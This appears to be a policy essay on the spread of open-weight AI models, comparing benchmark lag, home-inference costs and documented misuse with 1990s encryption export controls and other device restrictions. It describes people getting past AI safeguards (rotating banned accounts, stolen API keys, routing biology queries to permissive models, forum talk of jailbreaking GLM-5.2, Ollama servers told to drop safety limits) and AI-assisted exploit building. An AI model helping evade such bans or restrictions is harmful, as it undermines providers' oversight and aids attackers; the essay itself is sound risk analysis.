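Models can also improve without growing. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2, and by the company's own measurements, the new model did more than three times as well at exploiting vulnerabilities. If further training has the same effect on small models, owners of gaming cards could gain new capabilities without buying new hardware.

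### What benchmark scores leave out

Epoch warned in 2025 that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag "may be somewhat longer". One possible example in its data is Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which is small enough for a phone. It scored 61% on a set of graduate-level science questions, slightly better than the 60% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. On a broader exam, Hunyuan scored 52% and Sonnet 77%. Tuning could explain the difference between the two tests, but so could size, since a small model has less room to store facts.

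CAISI has better evidence, though for a large model. It keeps one benchmark, PortBench, private so that developers can't train on it. Models have to rewrite a working program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the hidden checks, Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%. On a public software benchmark, the same models scored 75%, 87% and 81%, which makes GLM-5.2 look much closer to GPT-5.5. If an open model with 744 billion weights falls this far behind on an unfamiliar test, the public scores of models a twentieth of its size deserve at least as much suspicion.

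The public test may also be too easy. When most models score near the maximum, large differences in ability no longer show. Epoch AI found that this had hidden how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to use one fixed set of benchmarks for comparisons over several years, because each benchmark belongs to the period when it was written.

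Quantisation adds another gap between the tests and home use. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips at 8 bits per weight, which takes about 744 GB, and checked on two benchmarks that it matched Z.ai's published scores. That match is weak evidence of how well a 4-bit copy would perform, especially on long tasks where one small error can spoil later steps.

Long tasks also run slowly on home machines. On The Last Ones, UK AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens per run and estimated that a run with GLM-5.2 cost $46. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million tokens of output and $0.26 per million tokens of input that the model has already processed. At those prices, at most about 5 million of the tokens could have been output. A home machine generating 40 tokens per second would need about 34 hours to write that many, not counting the time to process the input. An attacker who needed ten attempts would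 have to wait two weeks or rent faster machines from a host.

Some attacks need far more computation. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the fixes had reached users. This succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If GLM-5.3 costs about as much per token as GLM-5.2, producing one such exploit could take a home machine up to a month.

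Newer models may add to the wait. GLM-5.2 is the same size as its predecessor, GLM-5.1, but used 43,000 output tokens per task, up from 26,000. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern across the industry. Although a given score became much cheaper to reach, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose because the best models had grown and reasoned at greater length. A small mixture-of-experts model avoids most of this problem. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B uses about 3 billion weights per token, so the same memory would in theory allow more than 500 tokens per second, but a model like that may still be unable to finish a long attack.

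### After the jumps of 2026

In July UK AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The open model Kimi K3's results seemed to justify that caution. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

A clearer answer came by December from UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, although neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published the weights in early November, so the lag was about five months, and UK AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately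 reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing it, so the company may have been closer to the frontier than the published weights suggest.

Five months is therefore a reasonable guess for the first delay on hacking, though American chip controls could lengthen it by slowing Chinese developers. Much less is known about the second delay, because GLM-5.3 and the Kimi models are far too large for a gaming card. If the small Qwen model's ten-month lag also applied to hacking, a model that fits on such a card would match Mythos Preview around February 2027. If memory needs fell only threefold per year from GLM-5.3's level, that would not happen until late 2028. The earlier date looks optimistic, especially for long tasks, where the evidence for small models is weakest, but GLM-5.3's rapid gains from further training are a reason not to rule it out.

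The adaptation buffer for Mythos Preview's exploit-building skills ended in August for people who can afford to rent a server, or who have a 512 GB desktop and can tolerate slow output.

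## Whether misuse moves to local models

It is hard to know how many criminals now run models like GLM-5.3 themselves, because the best records of AI misuse belong to companies that host models, and each company sees little beyond its own servers.

### What the hosts can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons design. Its investigators could often reconstruct an operation in detail because they could study what the users had asked Claude to do. But they picked the most notable cases, so the report can't show how common each kind of misuse is.

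People whom Anthropic bans or blocks often find another way to reach a hosted model. A man producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A hacktivist who attacked European political organisations used stolen API keys, which let a program use somebody else's account, for a month. One platform gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Its operator was back within days of a ban and later changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't identify those models or say whether they were open-weight.

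Anthropic can sometimes recognise a banned user who opens a new account. If the same person downloads a model and never comes back, the company's record simply ends with the ban. So it mostly learns about local models from people who use Claude alongside them, and the report contains three such cases:

- A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The platform writes dossiers on phone numbers with a language model on the service's own premises. Anthropic's ban ended the engineering help but did nothing to the platform.
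- A Chinese defence researcher connected targeting software to a self-hosted model on an internal network.
- Freelancers in Russia designed a swarm of attack drones that would each carry a small language model. They tested the software in simulation and on development boards.

All of these people had specialist skills or the backing of an organisation, and two of the three wanted a model that would work inside a closed network or a weapon, where a hosted service would be impractical. The Malian case also shows that a hosted model can help someone build a system that then runs without it.

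OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the company learned about China's "cyber special operations" when a person associated with Chinese law enforcement tried to plan one with ChatGPT. The strategy emphasises Chinese open-weight models that officials run locally. Yet *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes two later operations, probably also from China, that used ChatGPT to write their propaganda. OpenAI calls the choice of ChatGPT ironic and says it can't determine the reason for it. Its October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, also concerns people who used ChatGPT, in this case from Russia and Iran.

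Google's threat researchers found in February 2026 that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised to criminals as a private, self-hosted AI, actually ran on commercial models, including Google's Gemini. So people who pay for an unmonitored model may unknowingly be using a monitored one.

### Abuse imagery

The clearest evidence of harm from local models concerns sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It placed about two thirds of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under British law.

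The IWF knows this because its analysts examine the material itself, wherever it came from, so they don't depend on a model provider's logs. Their count is imperfect because they may mistake a realistic fake for a recording, and it misses people who never share their images. The analysts also usually can't tell from a video which model made it. The evidence for a link to local models comes mainly from what offenders tell each other. In a 2023 study of a dark-web forum, the IWF found offenders trading advice on open image generators that they could run offline.

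Hosted services have contributed too. In January 2026 the IWF reported criminal images of girls that forum users said they had made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. But xAI could at least restrict Grok afterwards.

### Malware and break-ins

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware powered by AI, which it named PromptLock. The program contained instructions for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model small enough for a gaming PC. It reached the model through Ollama, a popular program for local inference, and had it write new attack scripts each time it ran. ESET had found PromptLock on a public site where people upload suspicious files. It was a prototype by researchers at New York University, and nobody had used it in an attack, so it showed that the method works but not that criminals had adopted it.

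By June 2026, criminals were at least interested in open-source models. Hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. But Jason Baker, a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint who had described the discussions, cautioned that much AI-made malware in circulation wasn't very good. He thought most criminals still lacked the skill to use these models on a large scale.

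A much more serious case came to light on 30 September, when South Korean banks began to report break-ins. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, counts at least seven institutions and 68,000 people whose data the attacker exposed. Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, gives about 25,000 affected customers at Shinhan Bank but only 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. The data included names, incomes and loan limits. Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell about 3% over 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion. Some of that money might have moved even without the break-ins.

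The American security firm CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker combined ARTEX, a Chinese open-source tool for testing a network's defences, with several language models, mainly DeepSeek v4.1-flash, supported by GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly tied GLM-5.3 to a serious attack was therefore out of date within days.

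This is the strongest public evidence so far that open-weight models have helped with a large attack, but it doesn't establish local use. CrowdStrike traced the activity to two servers, but its findings don't show whether the models ran there or at a provider. DeepSeek and Z.ai both sell hosted access to their models. If the attacker was an ordinary customer, the provider had logs and could have closed the account. The security firm Deepwatch says suspected Chinese state hackers paired a DeepSeek model with Anthropic's Claude Code in a campaign against government systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. It is also unclear where the DeepSeek model ran in that campaign.

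CrowdStrike learned about the models at least partly from files the attacker left behind, which included requests for help with a résumé. If the attacker had been more careful, investigators might not have known which model, if any, was used in the break-in.

### Counting machines instead of crimes

Researchers have also looked for the models themselves. In January 2026, SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines, reported finding about 175,000 publicly reachable computers running Ollama. The count covered 293 days and 130 countries, and many of the computers were on home connections. Nearly half advertised tool use, which lets a model trigger actions in other software as well as write text. At least 201, about one in 900, had instructions for the model to drop its safety restrictions.

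Those 201 machines can't be used to estimate misuse. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so a scan finds only machines whose owners opened it to the internet, often by mistake. It would miss a careful criminal using a laptop behind an ordinary router. The scan also can't show what people ask the models, and a security tester might have legitimate reasons to want a model without restrictions. Exposed machines create a separate danger, because a stranger can use one for an attack that investigators then trace to its owner.

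Even legitimate use is difficult to follow. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a seven-month investigation of Chinese open-weight models in American business. They found that companies already use these models widely, but that much of this use is "hard to track" because a company can download a model once, alter it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

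*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, used Chinese models for tasks such as customer assistance and coding. The House committees had document requests, classified briefings and the companies' cooperation. They recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. That could help with companies that want to comply, but a person running a model at home has no product to label or customer to ask for the list.

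### The marginal-risk test

Finding that a criminal used an open-weight model isn't enough to show that the model made things worse. The criminal might have done the same with a search engine or a hosted chatbot. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to deal with this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the harm that open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models or existing technology, and they ask anyone who claims such a risk to take six steps:

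1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of how much open models add, after allowing for those defences.
5. Assess how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They applied the test to earlier research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies had skipped some steps. Their answers differed by type of harm, as do the answers for 2026.

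**Imagery.** Before AI, producing new images of child sexual abuse required access to a child or skill in editing photographs. An open image generator requires neither, and it works offline in any quantity. Existing defences rely heavily on matching files against lists of known images, which doesn't work on new ones. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from open models in a closely related area, fake sexual images of real adults, and the IWF's figures suggest the same for images of children. Hosted services such as Grok have also had failures, which lowers the marginal risk of open models somewhat, but a host can fix its service.

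**Cyberattack.** In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. Their judgment predates models that can build exploits and work through a network without help. The baseline for comparison has changed too, since criminals now get a lot done with hosted models. The hacktivist with the stolen keys used Claude to break into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic adds that none of the hacking operations it describes depended on a wholly new technique, and AI mostly replaced labour.

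Running a model locally, then, mainly helps an attacker by preventing anyone from interrupting the work. A stolen key stops working when its owner notices the bill, and a host can ban an account halfway through an attack. Avoiding these interruptions may matter more than a few months' difference in capability, since OpenAI argues that malicious groups can do real harm with "capable mid-tier systems". If OpenAI is right, each new open release probably adds less risk than its test scores imply, because people already have adequate older models on their disks. The marginal risk is probably real and has grown since 2024, but the South Korean case can't be used to measure it while nobody knows where the models ran or what the attacker could have done without them.

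No public evidence connects an open-weight model to a biological attack. Anthropic's five biology cases all involve working scientists using hosted models, and the company doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. In one case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two weak models, because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that the help was largely clerical. A stronger open-weight model run locally would not have those classifiers.

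But in another case Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application, in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. If hosted models already help with research this close to prohibited work, an open model adds less risk. Anyone planning an attack would also still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Evidence on the fourth step of the test is mostly missing for biology. Amodei's case for caution rests on the fifth step, that defence would be slow and the possible harm enormous, and the shortage of past incidents does little to weaken that case.

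### Why few reports don't show little harm

The test depends on evidence, and people who misuse local models leave less of it. Suppose that hosted and local models each help with 1,000 attacks in a year. If hosts notice one attack in five, and attackers' carelessness exposes one local case in 200, the public record will contain 200 hosted cases and 5 local ones. These rates are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, so the ratio of reports is almost useless for estimating the ratio of attacks.

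Published studies have this bias. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. The law firm cautions that Anthropic sees only activity on its own models and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. If they do, the sample leaves out the attackers who matter most.

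Victims notice a drained account or a hospital locked out of its computers whether or not the attacker's model kept logs, so a huge wave of successful attacks would be visible even if nobody could tell which models were used. Surveillance, failed attempts and early planning produce no obvious victim report, so the absence of known cases is very weak evidence about them in either direction. There is also no record of how many people tried a local model for something criminal and gave up because it was too slow or not capable enough.

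### Defenders with local models

Defensive use isn't logged either, although defenders have less reason to hide it. The best-documented example is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its July 2026 breach. The company had tried Claude first, so the case comes close to passing the marginal-risk test when applied to benefits instead of harms. The open model gave the defenders help they couldn't get elsewhere in time.

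Other evidence is thinner. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested GLM-5.2 on investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, and both found it about as good as leading American models. Axios reports that Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it would recommend to customers who wanted something close to frontier quality. These evaluations show that defenders could use the model, but not how many do. In South Korea, Park reports, the banks responded to the breaches by hiring specialists and using AI to test their defenses by attacking their own systems. ARTEX, the tool the intruder had used against them, was made for this kind of testing.

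## What controls on encryption achieved

Encryption software posed a similar problem for governments in the 1990s. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. This is as useful to drug smugglers as to banks, and anyone with a copy of the software can pass it on. The United States spent years trying to control its spread, and people at the time tried to measure the results.

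### Encryption as a munition

American law let people make, sell and use any encryption they liked at home, but exporting it generally required a licence from the State Department, which classed encryption as a munition. The fullest account from the time is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a 16-member committee, 13 of whom were cleared to see secret material. The controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let officials see and influence what companies were building. Senior intelligence officials accepted that eavesdropping would get harder in the long run whatever they did.

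In 1992 the government made it easier to export mass-market software whose keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The committee could find no analytical basis for choosing 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise.

The encryption that the controls allowed didn't hold up for long. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took eight days to find the key to a message from Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January a student at MIT also found a key in eight days, with a single $83,000 machine that could have tested every key in about 15 days. At that rate, the machine would have needed about 2,700 years to try every key of the 56-bit DES cipher, then a common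 standard.

Some encryption software spread abroad despite the controls. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that encrypted email with 128-bit keys. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann from 1993 until January 1996 and then closed the case without charges, so no court decided whether he had exported a munition. The investigation may have frightened other programmers, but the government could not retrieve the copies already abroad.

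### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government offered manufacturers strong encryption that they could export freely, on condition that the police could read the encrypted messages. The plan, called key escrow, relied on the Clipper chip, tamper-resistant hardware with an 80-bit cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how it worked.

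Every chip had a serial number and a secret "unit key". Two agencies each held a share of that key, and neither share was any use alone. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key to encrypt the conversation. The chip then sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors. The chip encrypted the whole field with another key, which was common to all the chips.

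An agent with a wiretap would record the field along with the call, decrypt the field with the common key and read the serial number. The two agencies would look up that number and hand over their shares of the unit key. The agent would combine the shares, use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and then use the session key to decrypt the call.

To stop people from leaving out the field, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it got a valid one. But the chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the field's checksum, not whether the encrypted session key inside was the real one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, realised that a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random field would pass about once in 65,536 tries. A user could have a chip test random fields until one passed, and then send that one. The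 other telephone would accept it, the NSA's cipher would fully protect the conversation, and the agents would recover a useless key. The user could run these tests in private, much as someone with downloaded weights can repeat a refused request.

The *New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page, but Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed anyway. A database of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target for spies. Clipper also required special hardware just when software was making encryption almost free. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around it, a telephone attachment that cost over $1,000. The government had to promise to buy many of them. Officials tried again with schemes called "key recovery" and gave up by the end of the decade.

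### Source code as speech

The export rules covered publication as well as sales. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Its source code (the version programmers write and read) filled less than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English, or the academic paper describing the method. It later dropped the requirement for the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995, and a district court held that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional.

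Late in 1996 President Clinton moved regulation of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and Bernstein challenged the new department's rules as well. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, a control on speech before it happens. American courts rarely allow prior restraints, and this one gave officials unlimited discretion, set no deadline once they had referred an application to the president, and allowed no appeal to a judge. The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive.

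Judge Nelson dissented because he thought encryption code was a tool and the majority had treated it as speech. Most people who want such code want to encrypt something, and few of them could read it. Nelson accepted that Bernstein might have a valid claim as an academic, but did not accept that the rules were invalid for everyone.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the majority's opinion on 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before they could, and the case went back to the district court. According to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a government lawyer told that court in October 2002 that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the judge ruled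 in July 2003 that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. When people cite the case as having established that code is speech, as they often do, they have the withdrawn appeal ruling in mind.

A second case set a more durable precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing code but would need a licence to export it electronically if it included controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code even though code is also functional. It added that national security can outweigh that protection, but the government would have to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The court sent the case back without deciding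 whether the export rules met this test, because the rules had changed.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government eased the rules for products with key recovery in 1996 and for 56-bit encryption generally in 1998. In January 2000, it allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* lists review before sale, reports after export, and a licensing process for sales to foreign governments and armed forces among the remaining controls.

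### Whether the controls slowed encryption down

Supporters of the controls pointed out that much of the world's traffic was still unencrypted in 1996, while critics pointed to the hundreds of foreign encryption products on sale. The National Research Council thought each side was partly right.

The argument that export controls delayed the spread of encryption rests on how people got their software. Anyone could download a separate encryption program, but most people used whatever came with their browser or word processor. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, where companies had little reason to build in encryption they couldn't export. Very few foreign companies built it into ordinary programs either, and a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software that included it.

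The best evidence comes from the United States, where strong encryption was legal. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit keys but limited the free download to 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans took the download. Netscape had already written the stronger version, so lack of skill can't explain why so many people ended up with the weaker one. In this case, the export rule weakened the security of Americans, whom it was not meant to restrict.

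Still, the controls weren't the only reason so much traffic was unencrypted. Few people used encryption even in America, where it was easy to buy, and the committee suspected that many didn't think about security. The controls also had no effect on major foreign powers, which designed their own ciphers.

The argument that controls mostly moved supply abroad relies on product counts. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. They judged foreign and American products to be of similar quality on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobbying group opposed to the controls, paid for part of the research.

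A count of products doesn't show how many people used them or how well they worked. Hoffman and colleagues found at least 167 products with ciphers stronger than DES, about a fifth of the total. The National Research Council's committee looked through brochures from an earlier version of the survey and found a British product that allowed one-character keys. But the committee had no reason to think American products were better on average, and customers couldn't easily tell which products were sound.

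Hoffman and colleagues also describe Brokat, a German company that sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European internet banking market. Critics correctly cited Brokat as evidence that the controls sent business to foreign companies. But Brokat could grow this way only because the controls had kept strong encryption out of the browsers German banks would otherwise have used, so its success is also evidence that the controls worked for a time.

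*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 survey and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Few had appeared in the earlier survey. About 44% of the foreign products were free, according to Help Net Security's *Government-mandated crypto backdoors are pointless, says report*. The 2016 survey came 16 years after the rules were relaxed, so it can't measure the effect of those rules, but it does show how easily people could avoid a new American restriction.

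The evidence suggests that the controls delayed strong encryption in mass-market products, probably by several years, but did little to stop anyone determined to get it. Nobody can say how many years, because demand was growing and computers were getting faster over the same period. The National Research Council recommended relaxing the controls gradually to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt, an argument very similar to Toner's adaptation buffer.

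The police had also worried that encryption would keep them from getting evidence. Blaze cites the official wiretap report for 2010, which covered 3,194 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. They had learned to get messages from the computers at either end. These figures leave out any wiretap that investigators didn't request because they expected encryption to defeat it, and they date from before most people carried an encrypted phone.

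### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

The rules for mass-market software had also set a 512-bit limit on one type of key that programs use to set up a secure connection. Keys of this type have to be much longer than the keys that encrypt the message, so 512 bits is weak. Companies no longer needed these "export-grade" options after 2000, but many left them in their software so that old programs could still connect. In 2015, researchers found two ways to exploit them.

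In the FREAK attack, an attacker sat between a browser and a website. The browser requested strong encryption, but the attacker changed the request to export-grade encryption. A server that still supported the old option replied with a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected a key it hadn't requested, but a bug in several major browsers made them accept it. The attacker could then work out the secret half of the key within hours on rented computers. Many servers reused the same key for long periods, so an attacker who broke it once could read and change many later connections.

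Logjam used the same trick against Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys. Here the weakness was in the protocol, so even a browser without bugs was at risk. Diffie-Hellman depends on a large prime, and many servers shared the same one. After about a week of computation on that prime, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute.

The people at risk in 2015 included Americans using American websites, whose encryption the export rules were never meant to weaken. Software makers share the blame because they kept the old ciphers for 15 years, though nobody made them. But without the export rules, they would have had far less reason to write those ciphers.

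### Britain's order to Apple

The newest dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage. When it is on, the keys to a person's backups and photos exist only on that person's devices, so Apple can't read the files even under a court order. The British government gave Apple a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain.

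In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that officials had issued a new order in September that covered only British users. The government refused to confirm any of this until 19 November 2026, when the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), a court that hears national security cases, confirmed that Apple had received a notice and found that admitting this would not harm national security (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

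The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. Apple's first challenge ended after what the judges call a change of circumstances, and it brought a second in July 2026. The hearing should take place in the first half of 2027. Until then, new British users can't turn the setting on. Apple has told existing ones that they will have to turn it off, but had set no deadline by late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Users elsewhere can still turn it on.

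A government spokesperson said the notice only requires Apple to go on helping the police as it has for years. Whatever the tribunal decides, the order has already changed what millions of people can get from Apple. Strong encryption is still available in Britain to anyone who cares enough to encrypt files with a free program before uploading them. When the 2016 survey came out, Bruce Schneier predicted that criminals would do something similar if American products had to include back doors, and that the people affected would be those who didn't know better. Two years later, technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ argued that criminals would not simply switch services. The order could eventually provide some evidence on this, but its secrecy will make that evidence hard to collect.

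### How far the comparison with model weights goes

Model weights are most like encryption software in how they spread. The National Research Council observed that one copy taken abroad could be used to make an unlimited number of others. The same is true of a model, even though GLM-5.3 is vastly larger than the encryption program Snuffle.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to harm. Encryption mainly protects the person using it, and the police lose evidence that they can often get another way. A model that writes exploits can directly help its user attack somebody else, and if a model helped to make a pathogen, there might be no other way to prevent the damage. So the fact that the worst predictions about encryption didn't come true offers little reassurance about model weights. Restricting weights, like restricting encryption, can also leave defenders worse protected, as Hugging Face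 found when hosted models wouldn't help it investigate a break-in.

Control before publication is also more likely to work for weights than for encryption. Bernstein could explain his method in a short paper, and a competent programmer anywhere could turn such a paper into software. The National Research Council concluded that export controls could slow the spread of encryption products, but not the spread of knowledge. Someone who knows how developers trained GLM-5.3 still doesn't have its weights. Frontier weights come from a few expensive training runs, so a government has a small number of companies to deal with, whereas Hoffman and colleagues counted 512 foreign companies making or distributing encryption. This advantage shrinks as training gets cheaper, and it disappears as soon as one capable developer publishes its weights, because everyone else can then use them without repeating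 the training.

American export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption because the world bought American software and foreign companies hadn't yet filled the gap. The United States no longer has that advantage with open-weight AI. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, and programs such as Ollama make them easy to run. An American export rule that covered only American weights would leave those models available.

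Delaying encryption mostly affected people who use whatever software they already have, but this was still very useful to the NSA, which wanted to read the traffic of very large numbers of people. A similar delay for AI models would also help somewhat against fraud or fake sexual images, where many casual offenders cause much of the harm. It would help much less against a biological attack, because a single determined person might be enough to carry one out.

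FREAK and Logjam have no direct equivalent in AI models either. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before release, which makes the model look a little like export-grade software, but nobody can use the weaker model to break into a conversation with a stronger one. A closer parallel would be a hidden override that a developer built into published weights for the authorities. If an attacker found it, the developer could not remove it from copies already downloaded.

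Both appeal courts ruled on source code, and neither considered anything like model weights. The *Bernstein* majority relied heavily on the fact that people write source code for other people to read. Snuffle, as Bernstein submitted it, couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added a missing component. Nobody reads a model's weights, and they work as soon as a suitable program loads them, so Judge Nelson's description of a tool fits them better than it fitted Snuffle. *Junger* helps publishers of weights more, because it holds that having a practical function doesn't remove First Amendment protection, and researchers do share weights to communicate findings.

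If a court did extend the protection to weights, mandatory testing before release could count as a prior restraint. A law with clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge would avoid the faults the *Bernstein* judges found in the encryption rules. The government would probably still have to show, as in *Junger*, that the restriction would materially reduce a real harm. That would be difficult to show if people could download an equally capable foreign model.

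## Which controls on other consumer devices lasted

Besides encryption, governments and companies have tried to limit what people could do with computers, disc players, copiers, graphics cards, drones and 3D printers. Of the six attempts below, one failed within days and another is still running after more than twenty years.

### Export limits on fast computers

The United States restricted exports of fast computers because they could help other countries design weapons. A company needed a licence to ship a machine above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and the limit eventually varied by destination. The controls were fairly simple to run at first. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) notes that before the 1990s the world had only a few supercomputers and American firms made almost all of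 them.

Ordinary computers then caught up with the limit. In 1992 it was 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), the official threshold for a supercomputer. By March 2002 a company could ship a machine of 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times the 1992 limit, to China or Russia without a licence. A typical new desktop in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 limit.

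In 1999, US export controls applied to Apple's Power Mac G4. Hoydysh (1999), testifying to Congress for an industry coalition that included Apple, rated the 450 MHz model at 2,775 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, the limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and much higher for civilian buyers. Exporters still had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping anything above 2,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers, and they needed a licence if any one of several departments objected. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes how Apple used the controls in its advertising. "Ban" overstates the restriction, since most civilian sales needed only the notice.

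Officials knew that the limit was out of date. In August 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* described computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS as "uncontrollable" because they were widely available. But the law required about 180 days' notice to Congress, so the new military limit did not take effect until 23 January 2000. Hoydysh complained that the industry's product cycles typically lasted three months. He was speaking for companies that wanted to sell more computers, but the government agreed with him on this point.

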